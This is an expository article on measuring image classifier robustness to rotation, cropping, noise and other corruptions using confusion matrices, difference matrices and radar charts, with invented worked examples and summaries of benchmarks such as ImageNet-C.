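# Confusion matrices and radar charts for analysing classifier robustness to input transformations

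## Classifiers, transformed inputs and the two charts

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list of classes. Developers usually test it on clean photographs and report its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy can drop sharply when the same pictures are rotated, cropped, blurred or noisy. Analysts use two charts to see where it drops. A confusion matrix is a table that counts inputs by actual class and predicted class. A radar chart plots several scores, often one per type of transformation, on axes extending from a common centre, and joins them into a polygon.

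*A Visual Approach for Probing Learned Models* (Tagscherer, 2018), a bachelor thesis from the University of Stuttgart, describes a case that calls for both charts. A fictional software engineer runs a phone app for sharing photographs of food and wants it to suggest labels for each upload. She is not a machine-learning expert, so she looks for an existing model. Her users hold their phones at an angle, cut off part of the plate and take pictures in dim restaurants, where the camera adds noise. The models she compares are real, and her problem is common. She can't tell from published accuracy on clean pictures which model will cope with her users' photographs.

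Input transformations are changes made to an input before it reaches the classifier, such as rotation, cropping and added noise. Each of these is a distortion type, and its degree is called severity, which researchers often grade from one to five. The original image is the clean input, and performance on clean inputs is the baseline. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (2025), the corruption type, the severity and the clean image together determine the corrupted image.

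*AgroVisNet* (2026) shows why severity needs its own term. It presents a network that recognises diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd from photographs, with 99.57% accuracy on clean images. Averaged over five severities, JPEG compression lowers accuracy by 7.72 percentage points and Gaussian blur by 9.18. But through severity four, accuracy stays above 95% under JPEG compression and above 90% under blur. It then falls to 67.81% and 64.06% at severity five, which accounts for around four fifths of each average loss.

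### When the label survives

Counting a classifier's errors on transformed images assumes that each clean image's label is still correct after the transformation. *OmniPrint* (2022), which describes a generator of printed characters, calls a transformation label-preserving if a human reader would still see the same meaning in the image. For videos, *Retro-Actions* (2019) writes the condition as $f(T(v)) = f(v)$ for every video $v$, where $f$ is the true labelling and $T$ is the transformation. If $T$ changes the label of even one video, it is label-altering.

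Rotating a photo of a plate of pasta doesn't change its correct label, but rotating a digit can. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) adds that a 1 turned by 90 degrees becomes the Chinese character for one. Cropping can also make one digit look like another. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) dropped sideways shifts, along with rotations, from its training on house numbers, because an 8 pushed halfway out of the frame looks like a 3. If a model answers "9" to an inverted 6, the confusion matrix counts this as an error, although a human viewer would call it a correct reading.

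One remedy is to limit the range of the transformation, and another is to remove the affected classes. *Learning Equivariant Representations* (2020) removed the sixes and nines from a dataset of rotated house numbers. The error of an ordinary residual network still rose from 2.09% to 5.39% under rotation, so the network had a weakness that was not due to the ambiguous digits.

Heavy damage raises a different problem, because the label may be formally unchanged even when nobody can see the object any more. Researchers disagree on how serious this is. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts common corruptions such as blur and noise as safe, on the grounds that they preserve the true label. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity five because it often obscures the target object, and *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) discards zoom blur and motion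 blur because they may change what the picture means. Yet *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in testing only at severity five, where errors are most likely to involve pictures that people cannot recognise either.

Human viewers can check directly whether a transformed image still fits its label. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) had 19 people classify distorted images in a darkened laboratory, over 11,400 trials in all, to compare models with people on the same kinds of distortion. Few robustness tests come with such data, and without them, whoever chose the transformation must judge whether the label still applies.

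### Average case and worst case

The word "robustness" covers two quite different quantities. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as an average. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right],$$

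the probability of a correct label on a corrupted image, averaged over the corruptions. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst change that an attacker could find:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern added to the pixels and $b$ is a small budget that caps its size. Taken literally, the formula defines a single pattern that does the most harm across all images, but many attacks compute a new pattern for each image. In both cases, the attacker tailors the pattern to the classifier. By contrast, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) points out that rain and sensor noise do not depend on the model.

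The average depends on how often we assume each corruption occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the weights in $C$ to approximate real-world frequency, but their benchmark gives every type the same weight. For the food app, noise from dim restaurants should get a large weight and snow almost none.

A classifier can perform well on average and still fail in the worst case. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) illustrates this with a four-class toy problem in which the classifier makes no errors on the original points. The paper determines which other classes each point could reach through a bounded change, and collects the results in a matrix. About 74% of points in class 0 could reach class 1, about 14% could reach class 2 and none could reach class 3. The matrix looks like an ordinary confusion matrix but has to be read differently,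 because it shows which class changes a deliberate search could produce rather than counting the predictions the classifier made. Its rows need not add up to 100%, since the same point may be able to reach several classes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also measure stability, the probability that a small change to the input leaves the prediction unchanged. This requires no labels, but a model that repeats the same mistake gets a perfect score.

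### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most published figures on common corruptions come from two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. ImageNet-C starts from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applies 15 corruption types:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
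- digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the whole set. As *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) notes, each version holds 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, or 50 per class. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in 10 classes, so each version has 1,000 images per class.

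Some papers count 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C rather than 15. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) explains that 15 are for testing and four more are for validation, and that some authors average over all 19. Two CIFAR-10-C scores are therefore not always comparable.

The small set takes less compute to run and has more images per class, but its results may not carry over to the large one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), a forerunner of the ImageNet-C paper, found that results on 32-by-32-pixel images did not predict corruption robustness on larger images. ImageNet-C images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage.

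Neither set includes plain rotation or cropping among its 15 types, so the app's engineer could look up how a model handles noise but would have to make her own test images of tilted and cut-off plates. Li and colleagues argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on pictures scraped from the web, which already include plenty of blur and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect exposure during training more than an ability to handle new kinds of damage. Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics built from other pictures, on 16 broad classes.

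### Reading a confusion matrix

The invented counts below show how a model might classify 200 noisy photographs of three dishes. Rows give the actual class and columns the predicted class, as in the *confusion_matrix* function of the software library scikit-learn.

| Actual class | Predicted soup | Predicted curry | Predicted salad | Total | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Soup | 90 | 8 | 2 | 100 | 90.0% |
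| Curry | 27 | 30 | 3 | 60 | 50.0% |
| Salad | 3 | 2 | 35 | 40 | 87.5% |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 | |
| Precision | 75.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | | |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their sum divided by the total, here (90 + 30 + 35) / 200, or 77.5%. Recall is the share of a class's inputs that the model labels correctly, calculated along the class's row. The model labelled 30 of 60 curries correctly, so recall for curry is 50%. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, calculated down the class's column. Of the 120 pictures the model labelled soup, 90 were soup, so precision for soup is 75%. Some authors swap rows and columns, so a reader who doesn't check the axis labels may confuse recall with precision.

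F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, so a low value of either pulls it down. It equals twice the diagonal cell divided by the sum of the class's row and column totals. That gives 0.818 for soup, 0.600 for curry and 0.875 for salad.

A macro average is the mean over classes, so a rare dish counts as much as a common one. Here macro recall is 75.8%, macro precision 79.2% and macro F1 0.764. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that these averages react differently to the mix of classes. If the number of curries in the example doubles and the model still confuses each dish with the others at the same rates, recall for each class and macro recall do not change. But precision for soup falls from 75% to 61%, because more curries are misclassified as soup, and accuracy falls to 71%. This problem affects comparisons between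 datasets, but not comparisons of the same pictures before and after a transformation, where the row totals stay fixed.

Two different formulas are called macro F1. The figure of 0.764 is the mean of the three F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) instead defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall, which gives 0.775 for the same table. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) prove that the gap can approach 0.5 and show that the two formulas can rank classifiers in opposite orders. In one of their two-class examples, the classifier gets all 100 members of the first class right but also puts 10,000 of the 10,100 members of the second class into the first. The harmonic mean is 0.505, while the mean of the F1 scores is 0.020. Opitz and Burst recommend using the mean of the F1 scores. This matters for transformed inputs because a transformation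 that drives many pictures into one class produces the kind of lopsided errors that inflate the harmonic mean.

### Reading a radar chart

The matrix above describes one model on one distortion type. A radar chart sets the distortion types side by side. In this sketch, for another invented model, the centre stands for 0% accuracy and the end of each axis for 100%:

```
                        + rotation
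                        |
                        O
                       /|\
                      / |\
                     /  | \
                   /    |  \
                  /     |  \
                 /      |   \
                /       |    \
               /        +     \
              /      .     .  \
            /    .        -----O
           /  .-----------        .
          O-----                      .
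       +                                 +
     crop                              noise
```

The distance of each corner from the centre shows the model's accuracy on one transformation. This model labels 80% of rotated photographs correctly, 80% of cropped ones and 40% of noisy ones, so its outline is closer to the centre on the noise axis. Only the corners are measurements, and the lines between them just connect them. A second model would add a second outline on the same axes. Tagscherer's chart compares the large Inception V3 with the much lighter MobileNet V1 in this way. The two networks score almost the same on rotation and cropping, but MobileNet V1 does clearly worse on noise.

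The mean of 80%, 80% and 40% is about 67%, the same as for a model that scored 67% on every axis. For the food app, the choice between the two models would depend on how many pictures come from dim restaurants. Real models differ in this way too. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), the proposed model has a lower error than a rival on Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (0.459 against 0.628) but a higher error on brightness changes (0.240 against 0.174). The paper warns against reading such results as a single global claim of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich do offer a single score, the mean corruption error, which scales a model's errors on each of the 15 corruption types by an older network's errors and then averages the results.

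Any such average hides which classes fail, on which distortions, and what the wrong answers are. The radar chart shows which distortions cause failures, usually with all classes combined at each corner. The confusion matrix shows which classes fail and what the classifier predicts instead, for one distortion type at one severity. In the example, the matrix shows that curry is the weak class and that the classifier labelled 27 of the 30 missed curries as soup, neither of which can be seen from the 77.5% accuracy. However, an analyst would need 75 matrices of a million cells each to cover ImageNet-C in full.

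## What a confusion matrix reveals and discards when inputs are transformed

A confusion matrix for noisy photographs includes both errors caused by the noise and errors the classifier also makes on clean photographs. To see the effect of the noise, an analyst can run the classifier on the same photographs with and without noise, then subtract the matrix for the clean photographs from the matrix for the noisy ones.

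### The difference matrix

Let $C_{ij}$ be the number of clean images of class $i$ that the classifier labels $j$, and let $C'_{ij}$ be the same count after the transformation. The difference matrix is

$$D = C' - C.$$

Every row of $D$ sums to zero. Class $i$ has the same $n_i$ images in both runs and the classifier gives each image exactly one label, so

$$\sum_j D_{ij} = n_i - n_i = 0.$$

Subtracting the confusion matrix for the original images from the one for the transformed images gives the change in each entry. Each row of this difference matrix sums to zero because the number of images in each class stays the same. If a class loses 40 correct answers, the errors in its row increase by 40. The sum of column $j$, which need not be zero, is the change in how often the classifier predicts $j$. The sum of the diagonal divided by the number of images is the change in accuracy.

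The row rule fails if the two runs use different images, in which case the analyst should compare rates rather than counts. It also fails if some images get no answer, unless the matrix has a column for missing answers. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) added such a category for its human participants, who failed to respond in 1.2% of trials.

That paper coined the term "confusion difference matrix", but it subtracted a network's matrix from a human one. *NEO* (Görtler, Wongsuphasawat and colleagues, 2022) suggests subtracting the matrices of two versions of a model to find the biggest changes. The arithmetic is the same in a robustness test, where the model stays fixed and the images change.

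### Two failures with the same accuracy

Suppose a classifier sees 100 images each of cats, dogs and frogs, first clean, then with noise, then rotated. Each entry in this table of invented results shows how many images the classifier labelled cat, dog and frog, in that order.

| Actual class | Clean | Noise | Rotation | Noise minus clean | Rotation minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 / 8 / 2 | 50 / 10 / 40 | 50 / 45 / 5 | −40 / +2 / +38 | −40 / +37 / +3 |
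| Dog | 10 / 88 / 2 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 45 / 50 / 5 | 0 / −38 / +38 | +35 / −38 / +3 |
| Frog | 1 / 1 / 98 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | −1 / −1 / +2 | −1 / −1 / +2 |
| Column total | 101 / 97 / 102 | 60 / 60 / 180 | 95 / 95 / 110 | −41 / −37 / +78 | −6 / −2 / +8 |

Accuracy falls from 92.0% to 66.7% under both transformations. Recall is also the same: 50% for cats, 50% for dogs and 100% for frogs, so the two difference matrices have identical diagonals. But noise makes the classifier mistake cats and dogs for frogs, while rotation makes it confuse cats and dogs with each other.

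The noise and rotation matrices differ only in their off-diagonal cells. These cells count towards the column totals used to calculate precision, so precision for frog is 55.6% under noise (100 of 180) and 90.9% under rotation (100 of 110). Precision for cat is instead higher under noise, at 83.3% compared with 52.6% under rotation. Averaging over the classes nearly cancels out these differences. Macro F1, the mean of the three classes' F1 scores, is 0.655 under noise and 0.659 under rotation.

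Real classifiers can also make different errors at equal accuracy. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, the human participants saw much noisier images than the three networks did, so that both reached about the same accuracy. Few cells of the difference matrices showed a significant difference at 80.5% accuracy, but people and networks made clearly different mistakes at 45.6% and 16.8%. An analyst can compare noise with rotation in a similar way, by choosing severities that reduce accuracy by the same amount and then comparing the off-diagonal cells.

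### Patterns in the cells

When a diagonal fades, its cells lose many images, which are scattered thinly over the rest of the matrix. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), which compared people with networks on images whose shapes or colours had changed, describes a diagonal that "dissolves rapidly" for the networks. This pattern suggests that the predicted labels are now only weakly related to the pictures. An ImageNet class that loses 30 of its 50 images from the diagonal may add just one image to each of 30 other cells, so in a large matrix the losses are much easier to see than the gains.

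A vertical line means that one column gains images from many unrelated classes. In the example, frog is such a bucket class under noise, and its column grows from 102 predictions to 180. Its recall rises from 98% to 100%, but only because the classifier predicts frog so often. A gain on the diagonal is therefore weak evidence of robustness when the column total has grown too. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* reports, as a surprising finding, that the networks still recognised gorillas and baboons better than people did under heavy distortion. A bias towards those two answers could produce the same result, and the column totals can be used to check for it.

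*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* measures this bias with the entropy of the predicted labels,

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of predictions that go to class $j$. Entropy is highest when the classifier uses all labels equally often, and zero when it uses only one. With three classes the maximum is 1.585 bits. The invented classifier reaches 1.581 bits under rotation and 1.371 under noise. In the paper, two of the three networks came close to zero under strong noise.

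In a block pattern, the classifier confuses similar classes within a group but seldom assigns a label from outside it. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo et al., 2017) measures this with group-level recall, the share of a group's images that receive any label from the same group. If cats and dogs are grouped as pets, the group's recall is 98% on clean images, 95% under rotation and 60% under noise. The rotation would hardly matter for an app that only has to tell pets from frogs.

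A transformation can also move errors out of their block. When Alsallakh and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale, the group-level precision of GoogLeNet (2014) dropped by 67% for dishes and 60% for fruit. The network mostly assigned the food pictures to other groups, such as tableware, cookware and fungus. Precision did not drop for electronic equipment, which comes in many colours in the training pictures.

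When a classifier swaps two classes, the cells for that pair on both sides of the diagonal grow together. Under rotation, the classifier labels 37 more cats as dogs and 35 more dogs as cats. These errors nearly cancel in the column totals, which change by only −6 for cat and −2 for dog. Someone who monitors a running app without knowing the correct labels could detect the failure under noise by counting how often each label appears, but not the failure under rotation.

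If only one of the two cells grows, the model is mistaking one class for the other more often, but not the reverse. Görtler and colleagues surveyed 20 people at Apple who work with classifiers, and one described looking for this direction of confusion. A symmetric measure of how similar two classes look to the model would not show it.

### Counts, rates and class order

The values an analyst chooses to put in the cells affect whether these patterns are visible. Raw counts make large classes stand out. In the earlier example of 200 noisy food photographs, the model labelled 27 curries as soup and 8 soups as curry. Divided by row totals, these errors are 45% of the curries and 8% of the soups, so the confusion looks very one-sided. Divided by column totals, they are 22.5% of the soup predictions and 20% of the curry predictions, so the confusion looks almost even.

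A confusion matrix can be normalised by row or by column, and both readings are correct. A row-normalised cell estimates $P(\text{predicted} \mid \text{actual})$, such as the chance that a picture of curry is labelled soup. A column-normalised cell estimates $P(\text{actual} \mid \text{predicted})$, such as the chance that a picture labelled soup shows curry. On the diagonal, these rates are recall and precision respectively.

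Görtler and colleagues show that raw counts can hide a model's poor performance on some classes. Their example is a published matrix for a model that detects 13 kinds of interface element in phone screenshots. About 42,000 pieces of text and 18,000 icons dominated the matrix's colours, and the model seemed to do well on every class. After normalisation, the matrix showed that ticked checkboxes had low recall and low precision, partly because the model confused them with icons.

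For a difference matrix, the choice of normalisation can change which class appears most affected. With row normalisation, the noise example shows losses of 40 percentage points for cat and 38 for dog, and a gain of 2 for frog. With column normalisation, cat falls by only 5.8 points, from 89.1% to 83.3%, while frog falls by 40.5 points, from 96.1% to 55.6%. A developer who wants to know which animals the model fails to recognise needs row normalisation, while a user who wants to know whether to believe the label "frog" needs column normalisation.

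Column rates can also become undefined under strong distortion, because a class that the classifier never predicts has a column total of zero. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, compared people with networks on noisy and blurred images, and their captions describe matrices normalised by predicted class. Networks not trained on distorted images tended to predict a single class at high distortion, so the rates for the other classes must rest on very few predictions.

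On clean images, correct answers usually outnumber any one confusion by so much that they take up most of the colour scale. Alsallakh and colleagues leave out the diagonal by default and offer a logarithmic scale for the other cells. A difference matrix has a similar imbalance, because each diagonal cell contains the entire loss of its row while the gains may be spread over hundreds of cells. Hiding the diagonal makes bucket classes and blocks easier to find, but also hides how much each class lost.

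Reordering the classes changes which cells are adjacent but not the values in them, provided that rows and columns follow the same order. In the order cat, dog, frog, the rotation errors fall within a square in the top left corner. In the order cat, frog, dog, the same errors are in opposite corners. A reader can still connect them when there are three classes, but this is practically impossible with 1,000.

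Alsallakh and colleagues sorted the ImageNet classes by similarity and consistently found two large blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, that held more than 98% of all misclassifications. If errors fell at random, two equal blocks would hold about half of them. Sorting the classes by WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into a hierarchy, gave the same grouping. Alphabetical order would have scattered these errors over the whole matrix.

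However, a class order that works well for clean images may not suit transformed ones. Classes that become confusable only in greyscale may be far apart in an order based on clean confusions. Re-sorting the transformed matrix would bring them together, but the analyst must then apply the new order to the clean matrix too, or the subtraction would compare unrelated cells. A sorting algorithm that searches for dense blocks is also likely to find some among chance errors. An order fixed in advance avoids this, though it can hide real blocks. For example, Alsallakh and colleagues found that the network often confused two groups of fruit that are in separate branches of WordNet.

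### Losses and gains behind one cell

Even a well-ordered difference matrix only contains net changes. Suppose that a class has 120 images, and that the classifier labels 90 of them correctly when they are clean and 80 correctly under noise. The diagonal cell of $D$ is −10. At least two quite different histories fit this number:

| Prediction before and after | Case A | Case B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right, then right | 80 | 65 |
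| Right, then wrong (losses) | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong, then right (gains) | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 30 | 15 |
| Right before | 90 | 90 |
| Right after | 80 | 80 |

In case A, the noise caused ten new errors and corrected none. In case B, it caused 25 and corrected 15. Such corrections can happen when cropping removes a misleading background, for example, or they can mean that the classifier was close to guessing. A developer who looks only at the net loss of ten correct answers in case B would miss most of the 25 new errors.

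The number of predictions that change from wrong to right can't exceed the number of errors on clean images. In the three-class example, the classifier misclassifies only 10 clean cat images, so noise can have corrected at most 10, and between 40 and 50 went from right to wrong. More of these corrections can be hidden in classes where the classifier makes more errors on clean images.

The table above records only right and wrong. A full transition table also records the labels. For each actual class $i$, let $T^{(i)}_{jk}$ be the number of images that the classifier labels $j$ before the transformation and $k$ after it. Then

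$$D_{ij} = \sum_k T^{(i)}_{kj} - \sum_k T^{(i)}_{jk},$$

which is the number of images that arrive at label $j$ minus the number that leave it. The two confusion matrices supply the row and column totals of each transition table but not its cells, and many different tables can have the same totals. Building the right one takes no extra runs of the classifier. The analyst only has to store the prediction for each image rather than just the counts.

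### Prediction churn

Research on updating models faces the same problem, because a new version with higher accuracy may still get some images wrong that the old version got right. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines churn as the share of examples on which two models predict different labels. If one model has 90% accuracy and the other 91%, churn can be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. For robustness, the comparison is between one model's predictions before and after the transformation:

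$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[h(x_n) \neq h(T(x_n))\big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier, $T$ the transformation and $N$ the number of images. This is one minus the kind of stability that Hendrycks and Dietterich measure.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, since two correct predictions always agree. The three-class example has 24 errors on clean images and 100 under noise, so at most 124 of the 300 predictions changed. The positive cells of the difference matrix sum to 80 under noise, and each of those additions requires an image whose predicted label changed, so at least 80 predictions changed. Churn therefore lies between 26.7% and 41.3%. Rotation gives the same range, so churn would not distinguish the two failures either.

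*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) uses the term "negative flips" only for predictions that change from right to wrong, and treats changes from one wrong answer to another as benign. This is reasonable if only accuracy matters, but those changes can have other effects. If a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog in a clean image and for a frog when noise is added, the new mistake adds to the bucket class, and a user may find it much stranger than the old one.

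### Error consistency

Confusion matrices also can't show whether two distortions cause the same images to be misclassified. The same 50 cats may be misclassified under both noise and rotation, or the two sets of errors may not overlap at all. Overlap between the errors of different classifiers matters too. The engineer of the food app might combine two models to cope better with dim restaurants, but this helps little if both misclassify the same photographs.

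Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, object that comparisons of confusion matrices pool over single trials and so lose crucial information. They propose error consistency instead. It starts from the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. Two classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ whose errors are independent would agree at the rate

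$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

This can be high without any shared weakness: *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives the example of two independent observers with 95% accuracy, who agree on 90.5% of images. Error consistency corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is zero for independent errors and one for errors on exactly the same images. In the class of 120 images above, treating the clean run and the noisy run as two classifiers gives $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.583$. Observed agreement is 0.917 in case A and 0.667 in case B, so kappa is 0.8 in case A and 0.2 in case B. The confusion matrices can be identical in both cases.

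Kappa does not reach one even in case A, where the noise helped no image. Kappa removes only the agreement that the two accuracies would produce by chance, although *More Accurate, Less Human* describes it as free of the contribution of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. If exactly one classifier makes no errors, kappa is zero however many errors the other makes. For the frogs in the example, the classifier gets 98 right when clean and all 100 under noise, so kappa is zero even though 98 images keep their correct label.

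Klein and colleagues prove that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. They recommend aiming for an accuracy of around 75% and collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier, because the measure is noisy. Clean images usually give much higher accuracy than transformed ones, so error consistency is better suited to comparing two distortions, or two models on the same distortion, than to comparing results before and after a transformation. A transition table also suits before-and-after comparisons, because it doesn't need the accuracies to be similar.

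On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.331 between pairs of people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks agreed far more with each other. Two networks of different design and depth reached 0.793 on line drawings, which suggests that combining them would have helped little. Li and colleagues report values of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer models and people on distorted images, but without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier benchmark and found that the gap between people and networks remained, but many differences between networks were not statistically significant.

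Error consistency, in turn, ignores which wrong answer a classifier gives. Suppose that, in the three-class example, the classifier misclassifies exactly the same cats and dogs under noise and rotation. Kappa between the two conditions is then one. But the classifier labels 40 of the 50 misclassified cats as frogs under noise and 45 of them as dogs under rotation, so at most 15 of the 50 can receive the same wrong label both times. The confusion matrices show this difference. Klein and colleagues mention a variant of error consistency that compares the labels themselves, which would partly address this limitation.

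### Confidence, severity and cause

A matrix also omits the classifier's confidence. Many classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. If noise lowers the cat score for an image of a cat from 0.99 to 0.55 and it remains the highest, $D$ does not change, although slightly stronger noise might change the prediction. But $D$ records a full error if the cat score falls only from 0.51 to 0.49 and the dog score becomes the highest.

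The scores also rank the classes that the classifier didn't choose. *Visual Methods for Analyzing Probabilistic Classification Data*, by Alsallakh, Hanbury and colleagues, examined a simple classifier on 10,992 handwritten digits. The classifier's classification rate would have risen by about 8.3% if it had picked its second guess whenever that guess was right. Another 11.3% of the digits offered little chance of improvement. A confusion matrix counts both groups simply as errors, though the first group is probably much easier to fix.

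The least certain images are not necessarily the ones that will flip, so the scores may be a poor substitute for paired predictions. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) tested a similar assumption about retraining. It trained a second copy of each model on resampled data and noted where the two copies disagreed. On all eight held-out datasets, these disagreements predicted which labels would flip on retraining better than one model's uncertainty did. Retraining is different from adding noise, but the result is a reason to compare predictions directly where possible.

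A separate matrix for each severity shows how many images fail at that level, but not the level at which a particular image fails. Dodge and Karam measured the strongest distortion at which a person or network recognised each image. They showed the image at the strongest of five levels and moved to a weaker one only if the answer was wrong. This method assumes that a person or network that recognises an image at one level would also recognise it at every weaker level. Networks can violate this assumption, as the gains in case B illustrate, and the method would then credit them with correct answers at weaker levels that were not tested.

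Finally, a cell counts errors but does not show their cause. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed that GoogLeNet often misclassified greyscale images of strawberries, and they had to look inside the network to find out why. One of the units most relevant to strawberries responded to red objects and stayed inactive on the greyscale images. They also estimate that about 5% of the ImageNet classes are affected by problems in the choice of classes, such as separate entries for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which can cause errors that are not the classifier's fault. If blur increases the confusion between two such labels, the difference matrix will show the increase, but no change to how the model handles blur could fully remove the confusion.

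## What a radar chart shows, and how its design changes the picture

A difference matrix covers one distortion type at one severity. To compare fifteen types, an analyst has to reduce each matrix to a single number, such as accuracy. A radar chart is one way to show the fifteen numbers together. The meaning of its outline depends on what the axes stand for. Its size and shape also depend on the scale and order of the axes, which are choices unrelated to the model.

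### What the axes stand for

In robustness tests, each axis usually represents one type of distortion. The outline dips toward the centre on the distortions where the model performs poorly. The food app's engineer needs this version of the chart because she can compare those weaknesses with the conditions in which her users take pictures.

If the axes are classes and each value is recall under one distortion, the outline shows which classes the distortion affects most. The chart contains only the diagonal of the confusion matrix, so in the earlier example with cats, dogs and frogs, noise and rotation would give identical triangles even though the wrong answers were quite different. A radar chart has room for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the thousand in ImageNet.

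The axes can also be performance metrics, such as accuracy, precision and F1, for one model on one set of images. The chart can then show whether the model's rating depends on the metric. Metrics can differ in their units and in whether higher or lower values are better, so they need a common scale. Hugging Face's *Visualization methods*, part of the documentation for a model evaluation library, lists an option that reverses an axis when lower values are better. Meridian Labs' *Scores Radar By Metric* describes a function that plots percentile ranks, where 0.5 means a model did better than half of the others in the dataset.

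Ranks put measures with different units on a common scale, but they don't show how large the gaps between models are. If ten models have accuracies between 90.0% and 90.9%, the best and the worst still appear near opposite ends of the axis. Adding a few poor models to the dataset would push all ten outlines outwards, even though none of the ten had improved. The function shows absolute scores in tooltips, but these are missing from a printed chart.

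### Choosing a scale

The choice of scale matters even when every axis shows performance under a distortion. Suppose that noise lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 60% and model B's from 70% to 50%. A third, older model serves as a reference, and its accuracy falls from 55% to 20%. The value on the noise axis could be any of these:

| Value on the noise axis | Model A | Model B | Better model |
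|---|---:|---:|---|
| Accuracy under noise | 60% | 50% | A |
| Loss in percentage points | 30 | 20 | B |
| Loss as a share of clean accuracy | 33.3% | 28.6% | B |
| Error divided by the reference model's error | 0.50 | 0.63 | A |
| Rise in error divided by the reference model's rise | 0.86 | 0.57 | B |

The engineer should choose A, because it labels more of the noisy photographs correctly. A researcher who wants to know how much harm the noise does might prefer one of the measures that favour B. However, these measures can give weak models good scores. A classifier that guesses among ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time with or without noise, so it loses no accuracy. A chart of accuracy losses therefore needs the clean accuracies next to it. A smaller outline is better on this chart, unlike on a chart of accuracies, because it means the model lost less accuracy.

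The last two rows of the table correspond to the standard measures for ImageNet-C. Let $e_f(c)$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities. The corruption error divides it by the same figure for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the mean corruption error (mCE) averages the result over the 15 corruptions:

$$\text{CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c)}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c)}, \qquad \text{mCE}_f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \text{CE}_f(c).$$

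The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean images, $e_f(\text{clean})$:

$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c) = \frac{e_f(c) - e_f(\text{clean})}{e_{\text{AlexNet}}(c) - e_{\text{AlexNet}}(\text{clean})}.$$

Wang and colleagues write this measure with sums over the severities and use brackets to show that the clean error is subtracted at each severity. The formula in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* lacks these brackets, so a programmer who took it literally might subtract the clean error once instead of five times. For both measures, a value above 1 means that the model did worse than the reference.

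In the same forerunner paper, the mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but results on the relative measure got slightly worse. The paper concludes that the newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mostly because they made fewer errors on all images.

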